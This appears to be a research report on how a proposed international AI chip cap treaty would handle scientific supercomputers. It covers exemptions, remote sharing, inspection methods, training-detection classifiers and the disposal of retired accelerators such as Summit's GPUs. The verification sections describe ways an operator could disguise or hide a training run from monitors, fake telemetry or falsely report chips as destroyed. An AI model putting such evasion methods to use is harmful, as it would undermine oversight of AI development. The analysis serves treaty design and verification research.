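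Whether a weapons laboratory gets an exemption depends more on politics than on the rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, military laboratories that study protection against nerve agents share a one-tonne national allowance with civilian users. A chip treaty could likewise give each country an allowance and let its government choose between a weapons laboratory and a weather centre. Other countries would then have no reason to argue about whether simulating warheads counts as scientific computing.

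The university's 200 H100s cost around $6 million at 2025 prices. Students and staff from dozens of departments might use them, so a declaration of use would either be very long or just list "research". Inspecting the cluster individually would be expensive relative to its computing capacity, but the cluster could still do some harm. At 35 percent of peak speed, it would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 40 hours and 10^24 in five and a half months.

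University clusters could also add up to more than the leading scientific machines. Nobody has counted these clusters, but if, for illustration, 5,000 universities each had 200 H100s, they would have a million in total, six times the total for the six leading scientific machines. Replacing them every five years would take 200,000 a year, or 8 percent of world output after a 90 percent cut. A scientific reserve based only on the needs of national laboratories could therefore be far too small.

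The rules differ most for a public machine with tenants, such as Lux at Oak Ridge. Exempting Oak Ridge as an institution would cover AMD's half of Lux, while a use-based rule would cover only the scientists' half. Because a laboratory can't easily buy half a machine, AMD would then have to get the chips for its share from the ordinary capped supply. A rule for individual machines could approve all of Lux and limit what the tenants may run, but someone would have to check that they complied.

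A treaty could combine these rules much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It could set a fixed reserve of chips, approve the few hundred largest computers one by one, and let national science agencies distribute an allowance for small clusters. Chips for small clusters would count towards the reserve, so buyers could not get extra chips by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

### Countries with no large machine

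Any rule based on today's machines favours the countries that already have them. Four of the six leading machines are American, and they have 78 percent of the group's capacity. If a treaty only let laboratories replace existing machines, that share would stay the same while the cap lasted, and a country planning its first large computer could not get one.

Equal shares would have the opposite problem, because no country would get enough to replace an exascale machine. The six machines need about 32,000 H100-equivalents a year for replacements. Dividing that among 190 countries would give each about 170 a year, or 840 over five years. This is several times what MeteoSwiss uses for its forecasts, so it would still be a great improvement for many countries.

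The Diffusion rule also ignored population, so India and Switzerland would both have had the default cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents. The exemption for close allies caused more resentment, because it covered only 18 partners. Steptoe reports complaints from Poland and Israel, which were left out. Switzerland was also left out. A successor to Alps with the same 11,000 H100-equivalents would therefore have been too big for the small-order exception, and could have used more than a fifth of the Swiss allocation.

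The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. A ten-year delay would be hard to copy in an AI agreement because it would let some countries build large clusters while others could not. A fund could work if it paid for computing time.

Countries that stayed outside the MIRI agreement would do worst, because its members would refuse them chips by default, including chips for science. Scher and colleagues intend access to chips to be an incentive to join, but scientists whose governments refused to sign would lose access without having any say.

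### Sharing machines instead of chips

Countries without enough chips could use someone else's machine over the internet, as scientists already do. ECMWF forecasts the weather for 35 countries from one data centre, and EuroHPC gives researchers time on computers in other member states. Sharing would get more science out of the same number of chips, because a shared machine can be busy around the clock, while a department's own cluster may stand idle during holidays. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit.

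Sharing may be the only way for small countries to get large amounts of computing. An equal division would give each country 170 H100-equivalents a year, which would never add up to a machine for the biggest materials simulations. If 30 countries pooled five years of their shares, they could build one with about 25,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than JUPITER has.

The main objection is that users would depend on the country hosting the computer. A weather service has to issue warnings even when a cable fails or its government is in a dispute with the host country. Hospitals may not be allowed to send patients' records abroad. Universities would also lose some of the people who know how to run a cluster, and would find it harder to start again if the cap ended.

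Hosts can also change their rules. American officials used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule limits access only for certain customers, mainly Chinese companies, but it shows that a government can restrict remote users by nationality after they have come to rely on the service. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement could at first rent monitored chips in member states, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this if necessary.

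A treaty that offered remote access in place of chips would therefore need to guarantee that access, with a fixed number of hours for each country and limits on when a host could refuse. Small local clusters would still be useful for urgent forecasts, private data and teaching. Judging by MeteoSwiss's 124 H100-equivalents, a national weather service could keep its most important work at home with very few chips and send the rest abroad.

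## How could an exempt machine be kept from frontier training?

Inspectors could live on site, account for the machine's chip-hours, re-run some of its jobs and measure the power its chips draw. Together these checks would probably catch a training run of 10^26 FLOP, because a run that size would occupy even El Capitan for about 75 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take El Capitan about 18 hours and would be much easier to miss. Inspectors and cameras are ready to use, but most of the other checks are still research prototypes, and hardly anyone has tested them on simulations.

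### What a centre already records

Scientists usually have to apply for time on a public supercomputer. On Summit, the predecessor of Frontier at Oak Ridge, they submitted research proposals for peer review, according to *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019). A successful project typically gets a fixed number of hours, and its members get named accounts and agree to rules about what they may run.

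A program called a job scheduler then decides when each job starts and logs who submitted it, which nodes it used and for how long. Many centres also collect readings from the chips. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) draws on a year of scheduler logs and GPU readings from one working machine. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) uses similar logs to compare machine-learning jobs with other jobs. At that centre, machine-learning jobs on GPU nodes used 39 percent of the energy but made up only about 9 percent of the workload.

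These records are good enough for a science ministry, which wants to know that experts approved a project and that the project used its hours. They contain much less about what each program calculated. Centres mostly look for waste and faults, and *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) reports that staff at many German centres still did this by hand. One centre's dashboards flag jobs that occupy GPU nodes without using the GPUs, whereas a treaty inspector would look for jobs that use them heavily.

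A foreign government could not rely on the logs, because the centre's own staff control them. Even accurate logs can be hard to interpret. The three-month Apertus run on Alps would appear as dozens of separate jobs of up to 48 hours, and an inspector would have to work out that they all trained the same model.

Article VII of the MIRI draft would require "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster. Scher and colleagues list six methods: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations by the operator, and re-running declared jobs. The treaty's technical body would choose among them.

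### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and put cameras and seals on the cabinets so that nobody could swap chips or add cables unseen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start such inspections immediately if they had access to the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

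Inspectors would use cameras mainly to confirm what hardware is present and to stop anyone tampering with their other instruments. Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating, since a cabinet looks the same whether it is simulating a hurricane or training a language model.

The people around the machine may notice more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scientists who share a machine would notice if they lost it for 75 days, whereas the operator could pass off 18 hours as maintenance.

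### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that a machine's declared jobs account for all the chip-hours it could have supplied. The operator declares every job, including how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors verify as many declarations as they can and subtract the verified chip-hours from the machine's total. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, the machine passes.

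El Capitan's 45,000 chips could supply about 394 million chip-hours a year. At 35 percent of peak speed, the whole machine would need 18 of the year's 8,760 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP:

18 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.2 percent, or about 800,000 chip-hours

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a hundred times as many chip-hours, or about 21 percent of the year's total. The table shows the share of a year's chip-hours that would have to go unexplained on each of four machines.

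| Machine | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 0.2% | 21% |
| Alps | 0.9% | 85% |
| LUMI | 2.0% | Impossible within a year |
| University cluster with 200 H100s | 46% | Impossible within a year |

The training limit therefore determines how complete the accounts of a machine's use must be. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could leave a fifth of El Capitan's hours unexplained and still rule out a violation, but with a limit of 10^24 they would have to explain 99.8 percent. Scher and colleagues chose the lower number to leave a margin of safety, and a higher one would be easier to verify only because it would allow much more capable models. A treaty with the lower limit could still let inspectors accept rough accounts from universities and concentrate on the largest machines.

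The account of the machine's hours would also have to be cumulative across years, because an operator who hid 0.04 percent of El Capitan's hours every year would have enough for 10^24 FLOP after five years.

Idle time is easier to verify than the rest of the account, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones and inspectors could confirm idle hours with their own power meters. Those hours are worth checking, since a machine that closes for maintenance one day a month is idle for over 3 percent of the year, about 16 times the share that matters on El Capitan.

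It is harder to check whether a declared job needed all the hours the operator claims. Baker and colleagues list predicting the speed and power use of a given AI job on a given cluster as an open problem. Well-run language model training usually reaches 30 to 40 percent of peak speed, which gives inspectors a norm to compare against. Simulations have no such norm, because even an accurately declared simulation can leave most of a chip's arithmetic circuits unused while it waits for memory. Inspectors would struggle to tell a slow program from an exaggerated declaration.

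### Re-running a sample of jobs

Inspectors could test an operator's declarations directly by re-running parts of the declared jobs. The operator would keep each job's code and inputs and save snapshots of its memory as it runs. Later, the inspectors would choose two consecutive snapshots at random, load the first into another computer, run the code to the point where the second was saved, and compare the results. If the chips had been doing something else, the results should not match.

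The number of checks inspectors need depends on the training limit. If they choose chip-hours at random and a re-run always exposes a false declaration, the chance that n checks all miss is (1 − f)^n, where f is the fraction of hours falsely declared. For a 95 percent chance of catching a hidden run on El Capitan within a year, they would need about 1,500 checks if the run took 0.2 percent of the hours and 13 if it took 21 percent.

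This method is far from ready. Both sides must trust the second computer not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to fool a re-run.

Simulations add problems of their own:

- Computers may add up the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits, and in a weather model such differences grow. Inspectors would have to re-run short stretches and accept small discrepancies.
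- A trusted cluster would probably be small. The magnesium simulation on Frontier used about 32,000 accelerators at once, so inspectors might have to repeat part of it on Frontier itself, which would take time from other scientists.
- Snapshots can be enormous. The matrix in LineShine's benchmark run filled about 11 petabytes, and a simulation of that size would need as much storage for every snapshot.

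### Recognising training from measurements

Training uses power in a distinctive, repeating pattern. In each step, the chips run the model forwards, work backwards through it to trace its errors, and then update the parameters. During the update the chips mostly wait for memory, so power use dips briefly. A classifier, which is a small machine-learning program, can learn to recognise such patterns.

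Three studies have measured how well this works. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a working scientific cluster at MIT. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables.

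| | Tang and colleagues | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cluster with 448 Nvidia V100s | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to 8 chips at a time | One Nvidia H200 |
| Data | One minute from seven GPU sensors | Nine counters, read once a second | Current, read 10 million times a second |
| Question | Which of 26 neural-network designs? | Training or not? | Training, inference or non-AI work? |
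| Size of test | 3,430 jobs | 1,404 runs | 930 recordings |
| Best accuracy | 93% | 98.2% | 97% |

The MIT study is the only one of the three from a real scientific cluster, but it provides little evidence about simulations because all the labelled jobs were neural networks that Tang and colleagues ran themselves. Their result does show that readings a centre already collects contain a lot of information. Accuracy was 93 percent for a minute from the middle of a job but at most 83 percent for the first minute, perhaps because many programs start by loading data similarly.

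Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari built a classifier that separates training from other work, which is closer to what an inspector would need. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3 percent of other work. On El Capitan, a 3 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 15 times as many hours as a run of 10^24 FLOP needs, though a run of 10^26 FLOP would stand out clearly.

Results on a scientific machine could be better or worse. The 3 percent refers to half-minute windows. The false alarms may come from a few programs that inspectors could learn to recognise. But only 65 of the 1,404 runs were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of moving bodies. None used AMD chips like El Capitan's, and none used more than eight chips at once.

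Deliberate disguises were harder to detect. The classifier caught 92 percent of disguised runs on average when the type of disguise was new to it, but only 43 percent of the hardest type, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It caught nearly all the disguised runs that used several GPUs, which is reassuring because large training runs need thousands. However, the owner controls the software that reports the counters, so inspectors would first need a way to stop the owner from faking them.

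Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem by using a probe that belongs to the inspectors. They tested four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. With the same slowdown, El Capitan's 18-hour run would take between 25 and 59 hours. The detector was tested on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule that looked for the power dip during updates raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

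The method would need changes for a supercomputer. Many supercomputer chips plug directly into a circuit board and have no separate power cable to clamp. The recordings lasted only five seconds, and every training recording included a complete update. At the speed of the Apertus run, with a batch of 16 million tokens, updates would come about 5.4 seconds apart, so a five-second recording could miss one. Inspectors could avoid this by recording for longer.

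Network traffic might also help distinguish training from simulation, because training regularly combines results from all its chips, while many simulations mainly exchange data between neighbouring parts of a grid. But Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes confirming from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job. *Minos* (2026) finds that scientific jobs with similar performance can differ in power use, so inspectors would probably need several kinds of measurement.

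Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from simulation would not show whether a centre had broken the rules, because many scientists are allowed to train neural networks. It would correctly flag a weather centre training a successor to GraphCast, even if that work was allowed. It also would not show whether a hundred permitted runs were parts of one forbidden run. Some programs don't fit a single category, such as LineShine's climate model, which uses neural networks for part of its physics. Classification would mainly help inspectors check the accounts, because they could accept the hours that were clearly simulation and save their re-runs for the rest.

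### Checks built into the chips

A chip could keep its own record of what it ran and sign the record with a secret key that the owner could not copy. Inspectors would compare the record with the operator's declarations. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may need replacing.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Getting secure new chips into use might take another four years, though they hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two. A production cap would make such adaptations more important, because laboratories would keep their old chips for longer. Scher and Thiergart favour adding a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip. This processor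 could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two further controls. The first is a built-in cap on FLOP, which would stop long simulations as well as training runs if it counted all arithmetic. The second is a licence that the chip needs to keep working. Inspectors could renew a laboratory's licences each month if its accounts were in order, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down the computers that produce another country's weather forecasts. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

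### Limits on bandwidth and precision

Article VII(4) of the MIRI draft would also let the technical body restrict how chips operate. One option is to slow the links between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Slow outside links would hinder a large training run, which has to move changes to billions of parameters, more than the use of a finished model, which requires exchanging only short pieces of text.

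Simulations need fast links as well. The next table compares three jobs, each running on several groups of 128 H100s. Each group has an outside link of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate servers as one cluster. The simulation is a made-up example in which each group handles a cube with 2,000 grid points along each edge and ten 64-bit numbers at each point.

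| Job | Data each group sends | Time on the link | Calculation between exchanges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users at a million tokens a second | 4 megabytes a second | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | None |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 gigabytes per update | 45 seconds | 5 seconds | About 9 times slower |
| Simulating a fluid | 1.9 gigabytes per time step | 0.6 seconds | 0.015 seconds | About 40 times slower |

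On these assumptions, the limit would slow the simulation more than the training run it was meant to stop. The simulation sends less data but must send it after every very short step. AI developers are also finding ways to train with fewer data exchanges, which is harder to do in a fluid simulation because what happens at the edge of one region affects the next almost at once.

The effect on a laboratory would depend on the size of its jobs. A weather centre could run each member of an ensemble inside one group and hardly notice the limit. The magnesium simulation would have to spread over 250 groups and would become impractical. The limit also would not fully prevent training, since a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under nine months.

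A limit on numerical precision, by contrast, would slow training but not traditional double-precision simulations. If inspectors disabled arithmetic at 16 bits and below, a 10^24 FLOP training run on El Capitan would take at least six days in double precision instead of 18 hours. Hiding the run would then mean leaving nearly 2 percent of the machine's hours unexplained, up from 0.2 percent, which would make it easier to detect from the accounts.

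That gain would slow the work of scientists who use AI. Double precision is about 15 times slower on an H100, so a learned weather forecast that takes a minute would take 15 minutes. A weather centre could accept that, but training that takes four weeks would take more than a year. Laboratories would also lose emulated double precision. The limit would have to leave 32-bit arithmetic unrestricted, because ECMWF uses it for its daily physics forecasts.

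A bandwidth limit is easier to inspect than a precision limit, because inspectors can see slow cables and monitor them by camera. A precision limit would probably depend on software inside the chip, which would need security that chips now lack.

### Jobs that inspectors may not see

Some jobs are secret for commercial or military reasons. Companies that buy time on Lux can keep their work proprietary, but Oak Ridge could require buyers to accept random checks. If companies did not want foreign inspectors to see their code, a trusted cluster could re-run it and report only whether the results matched the original ones.

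Weapons laboratories would almost certainly refuse to hand over code, even to a trusted cluster, so inspectors would depend on measurements, which can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from physical signals, and a detailed recording of current might reveal something about a weapons code. But Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked nearly as well with only one reading in every 256. Negotiators could therefore agree on a probe that takes readings less often, or seal the probe and classifier in a box that reports only the type of work.

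The classifier would still need correctly labelled examples of normal work to learn from. Scher and Thiergart suggest getting them through temporary access to an operator's code, but a weapons laboratory could not easily allow such access. Without examples of the laboratory's simulations, the classifier might raise more false alarms there than at a weather centre, even under the MIRI draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites.

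Rival states have agreed to share sensitive measurements before. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

### Switching the machine off

If inspectors could not get enough assurance, Article VII(3) would require the operator to switch the AI chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Scher and colleagues expect that, until the technology matures, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. A laboratory that refused to admit inspectors could therefore lose the use of its machine on the day the treaty began.

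A shutdown would disrupt some centres much more than others. A materials scientist could wait a month for results, but a weather service has to issue its next forecast within hours. ECMWF could switch off its AI chips and keep issuing its physics-based forecasts. MeteoSwiss needs its GPUs to forecast, but its 176 main forecasting chips would take more than a year and a half to perform 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would have little reason to turn them off.

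Inspectors could also switch off only part of a large machine. With 1 percent of El Capitan running, or about 450 chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 75 days instead of 18 hours. Scientists could continue their smaller jobs while the two governments argued about the rest.

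## What happens to accelerators when a scientific machine retires?

Laboratories usually take a retired supercomputer apart, and what then happens to its accelerators is often not public. Oak Ridge switched off its Titan supercomputer in 2019, and most of Titan's GPUs went to a shredder. There seems to be no public account of where the GPUs from its successor, Summit, ended up, although together they were about as fast as 3,500 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. Chips this old are cheap today because newer ones are much better. A production cap would make them valuable again, and the MIRI draft would count each one as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

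### Why replace a machine that still works?

Titan was still the 12th-fastest computer in the world when Oak Ridge retired it after seven years to make room for Frontier. Livermore likewise retired Sequoia after eight years to make room for El Capitan, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020).

A computer room has a fixed floor area, power supply and cooling system, so an old machine that stays takes the place of a newer one. Summit achieved 148.6 petaFLOP/s on HPL and was rated at 13 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. That is about 11 billion operations per second per watt. El Capitan performs about 60 billion, so it does roughly five times as much double-precision work with the same electricity.

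Older machines also need more repairs, and manufacturers' support contracts often end after about five years. Oak Ridge ran Summit through most of 2024, nearly a year longer than planned, because scientists were still getting so much out of it. To do that, it had to replace a failing storage system, according to OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024). (OLCF is Oak Ridge's computing facility.)

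Lower electricity bills alone would not pay for new chips. About eight of Summit's Nvidia V100s match one H100 in 16-bit speed. The eight V100s draw 2,400 watts and the H100 draws 700, so at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour the V100s cost about $1,200 a year more to run. But an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, or $6,200 a year over five years. An owner with plenty of space and power would save money by keeping the old chips, but laboratories are short of both, so they replace them.

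### Where did the chips go?

The table shows four American retirements. Titan's and Cheyenne's chips were no faster at 16 bits than at 32, so their H100-equivalents are based on 32-bit speed.

| Machine | In service | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Fate of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, Oak Ridge | 2012–2019 | 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs | 75 | Most shredded, some kept as spares |
| Cheyenne, National Center for Atmospheric Research | 2017–2023 | 8,064 Intel CPUs | 11 | Auctioned to an undisclosed buyer |
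| Summit, Oak Ridge | 2018–2024 | 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 3,500 | Not public |
| Sierra, Livermore | 2018–2025 | 17,280 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 2,200 | Not public |

Titan's retirement is the best documented. OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how eight employees of Cray, the manufacturer, spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of equipment out of the building. Fifteen trucks took it to a recycling company in Dallas, which shredded the processors and circuit boards to recover gold and platinum. Cray sold only the memory for reuse. The GPUs had custom packaging, and separating them from their boards would have cost more than they were worth. Cray sent some to another Cray machine as spares.

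The number of GPUs in Summit is slightly uncertain. Data Center Dynamics gives 27,648, but Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer set to be retired in November* (2024) describes 4,356 nodes with six GPUs each, which makes 26,136. The lower count may leave out nodes that weren't used in the benchmark. The difference of roughly 1,500 GPUs is equivalent to about 190 H100s, enough for nearly 12 clusters at the MIRI draft's threshold.

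Livermore shut Sierra down in October 2025 and then dismantled it, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. Gonsiorowski (2025) told users in *LC User Meeting* that two smaller machines, Lassen and RZAnsel, had also retired. By the counts in LLNL's *Production GPU Clusters*, those two had another 3,384 V100s between them, which brings Livermore's total to about 2,600 H100-equivalents. Sierra ran classified nuclear weapons simulations, which may be one reason for the lack of detail.

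Cheyenne, a climate and weather machine, went to public auction in 2024. Its owner had kept it two years longer than planned because the pandemic disrupted supply chains, according to Popular Science's *For sale*. By then some of its cooling connectors were leaking. The winner paid $480,085 and had to hire professional movers for the 47 tons of equipment, according to Cowboy State Daily's *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000* (2024).

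### What do the disposal rules require?

A US federal agency that no longer needs equipment normally offers it first to other federal agencies, then to state governments and eligible non-profits, and finally to the public. Federal law also lets the director of a national laboratory give surplus research equipment directly to schools and universities. These rules favour reuse, but an agency can scrap equipment that would cost too much to pass on.

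The data on a retired machine need separate treatment. The US standards agency, NIST, says an owner can overwrite a drive, erase it so thoroughly that a laboratory could not recover anything, or destroy it. Oak Ridge chose to destroy the drives from Summit's old storage system, although the data were not classified. Staff removed 32,494 hard drives by hand, and a contractor shredded them. The seller of Cheyenne left that machine's storage out of the auction.

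Data protection is a weak reason to shred GPUs. Their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, which is why Cray could resell the GPUs from the Titan supercomputer. Classified sites may still insist on destroying whole boards, because small memory chips on them keep settings and control software even without power.

European Union waste law ranks reuse above recycling, and data protection law makes owners responsible for any personal data left on old equipment. For the largest machines EuroHPC owns, its 2021 regulation also requires at least five years to pass after acceptance before the governing board may transfer a machine to its host, sell it to someone else or decommission it. LUMI and Leonardo, which together have about 9,000 H100-equivalents, should reach that point by about 2028. Neither the American nor the European rules were written to track AI computing capacity.

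### What could Summit's chips still do for AI?

WikiChip, a reference site on processors, gives the V100's peak speed for AI as 125 trillion FLOP/s:

27,648 × 125 ÷ 989 ≈ 3,500 H100-equivalents

Summit's accelerators had the computing power of about 3,500 H100s, nearly 220 times the MIRI draft's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. Their 442 terabytes of memory is about 350 times the draft's memory limit. At 2025 prices, 3,500 new H100s would have cost about $110 million.

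In practice Summit would be much less useful than 3,500 H100s, partly because each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1 terabyte just to hold the parameters and the optimiser's working data, so one copy would need more than 60 V100s, compared with 13 H100s. The chips would then spend more time exchanging data. Nvidia researchers reached about 24 percent of peak speed when they trained a language model on 512 V100s in 2019.

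The V100 also lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a much wider range of values than the older 16-bit format. The BLOOM team first tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, but training repeatedly broke down. They suspected the older format was the cause and switched to A100s.

Retired accelerators also become harder to reuse as software support declines. In 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100, the GPU used in Summit, from version 13 of CUDA, its programming software. Older versions of CUDA still work, but new AI programs are increasingly written for newer chips. Summit also paired its GPUs with IBM processors that few AI developers support.

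These problems would slow down a government that wanted to break the training limit, but they would not stop it. At 24 percent of peak, all of Summit would perform 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. The electricity for those two weeks would cost about $350,000, even at the machine's full rated power. But a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest in 2025, would take 19 years.

### The second-hand market

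The Cheyenne auction shows how little an old supercomputer can be worth. Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* valued the used processors at around $50 each and the memory modules at around $65. Together, the parts would have fetched about $700,000, so the buyer could have profited by breaking up the machine. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* judged that Cheyenne would probably never run again.

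Used GPUs also lose value quickly. In 2025, resellers offered 16-gigabyte V100s like Summit's for a few hundred dollars or less. At $300 each, all of Summit's V100s would have cost about $8 million, less than a tenth of the price of new H100s with the same combined peak speed. Buyers paid less for them because of their limited memory, power use and ageing software. Buyers also needed special boards, because these V100s do not fit an ordinary computer's slots.

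Used chips are worth more to people who can't buy new ones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia A100s and H100s, which American rules barred from sale to China. One firm said it could repair up to 500 a month. Many of those chips must have reached China through smugglers or intermediaries. The best-documented smuggling cases involve new chips, and none seems to have been traced to a retired scientific machine. But the Shenzhen repairs suggest that used chips would be worth more under a cap, when new ones would be hard to get everywhere.

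### How would a cap change retirement?

A cap would make chips scarcer than space and electricity. If the price of an H100 rose tenfold, replacing eight V100s would cost $62,000 a year instead of $6,200 and still save only about $1,200 in electricity. A laboratory would do better to find another room and keep both the old machine and the new one. The pandemic kept Cheyenne running for two extra years, and a cap meant to last for decades could delay retirements much longer.

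The MIRI draft's ban on chip research would give laboratories even less reason to replace working chips. Once a laboratory had the best permitted design, a new machine would use as much electricity as the old one for the same work.

Under a cap, laboratories would want spare parts more than whole machines. Cray kept some of Titan's GPUs as spares when new parts were still easy to buy. The operator of an old V100 machine might pay well for a few hundred V100s from Summit.

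### Article V(7)

Under Article V(7) of the MIRI draft, broken, surplus and retired AI chips would all "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the coalition's technical body had arranged certification of their destruction. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods. They could not salvage or resell components without express permission, so Cray's box of spares would have needed approval.

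The rule is strict because a false report of scrapping would be an easy way to hide chips. A government could announce that it had shredded Summit, remove 27,648 entries from the chip register and move the GPUs to a secret site. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would struggle to tell how many GPUs a heap of metal strips had come from, so they would have to check the serial numbers before the shredding and then watch it happen.

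Titan's disposal would have broken several of these rules. Its GPUs travelled nearly 1,000 miles to a private company that uses confidential methods. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would have to approve such a shipment in advance, and inspectors could accompany it. Destroying the chips on site would be simpler. The shredder Oak Ridge hired could in theory destroy up to 3,500 hard drives a day. If a similar machine could shred GPUs at that rate, it would finish Summit's in eight days, although removing them by hand and recording their serial numbers would take longer.

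Under Article V(7), an owner could store a retired chip indefinitely instead of destroying it, but the chip would stay under monitoring. Scher and colleagues considered wider destruction of existing chips, which would lengthen the time a cheating government needed to build a superintelligence. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips.

### Should universities get the old chips?

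Many universities could use the accelerators from a retired machine. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) finds that American universities have considerably less computing than national laboratories and industry, even though it counts only about the top 50 universities. Universities in poorer countries have far less.

Oak Ridge rejected the idea of reusing Titan at a university. One staff member, quoted in HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), said that powering and cooling even part of the machine was not worth the cost to a university. Another said that one cabinet of new equipment could probably replace five of Titan's. Both arguments depend on the university being able to buy newer equipment, which might not be possible under a cap.

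Reuse has also worked before. When the University of Texas retired its Ranger supercomputer in 2013, it sent part of the machine to South Africa, where a national computing centre helped turn donated equipment into small clusters for African universities. Ranger used ordinary processors, so the case is better evidence about whether universities want old machines than about whether donating accelerators is safe.

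If Oak Ridge had divided Summit into lots small enough to stay outside the MIRI draft's monitoring, the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would have allowed 80 V100s per lot. Thirteen complete nodes, with 78 V100s, would fit within that limit. Summit would have made about 350 such lots, each as fast as ten H100s. At Summit's rated power and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, each lot would use about $26,000 of electricity a year. Cooling equipment and staff would add to that, but ten new H100s would cost over $300,000 even before a cap raised the price.

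One lot would need more than 13 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single university could do little harm with it. The danger is that someone could buy several lots and recombine them. Article V(3) of the draft would forbid governments from breaking up a large set of chips so that it no longer counts as a covered cluster. The clause is meant to prevent evasion, but on a strict reading it would also forbid these donations. Negotiators could allow them if every lot stayed on the register and its new owner could not resell it.

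Donations will become riskier as newer machines retire. Alps could supply about 800 lots, each below the memory limit, but if someone recombined the chips, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days. It would be safer to keep the chips from such machines in one monitored building and let universities use them remotely.

The rules for replacement chips could matter even more to universities. If a production cap allowed only replacements, a laboratory might have to show a destruction certificate for each old chip before it received a new one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for other parts of the MIRI draft, required navies to scrap old battleships as new ones replaced them. It is unclear whether the draft would require the same for chips. If it did, a laboratory that gave its old machine to universities would lose its claim to a new one,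 so few laboratories would donate their machines.
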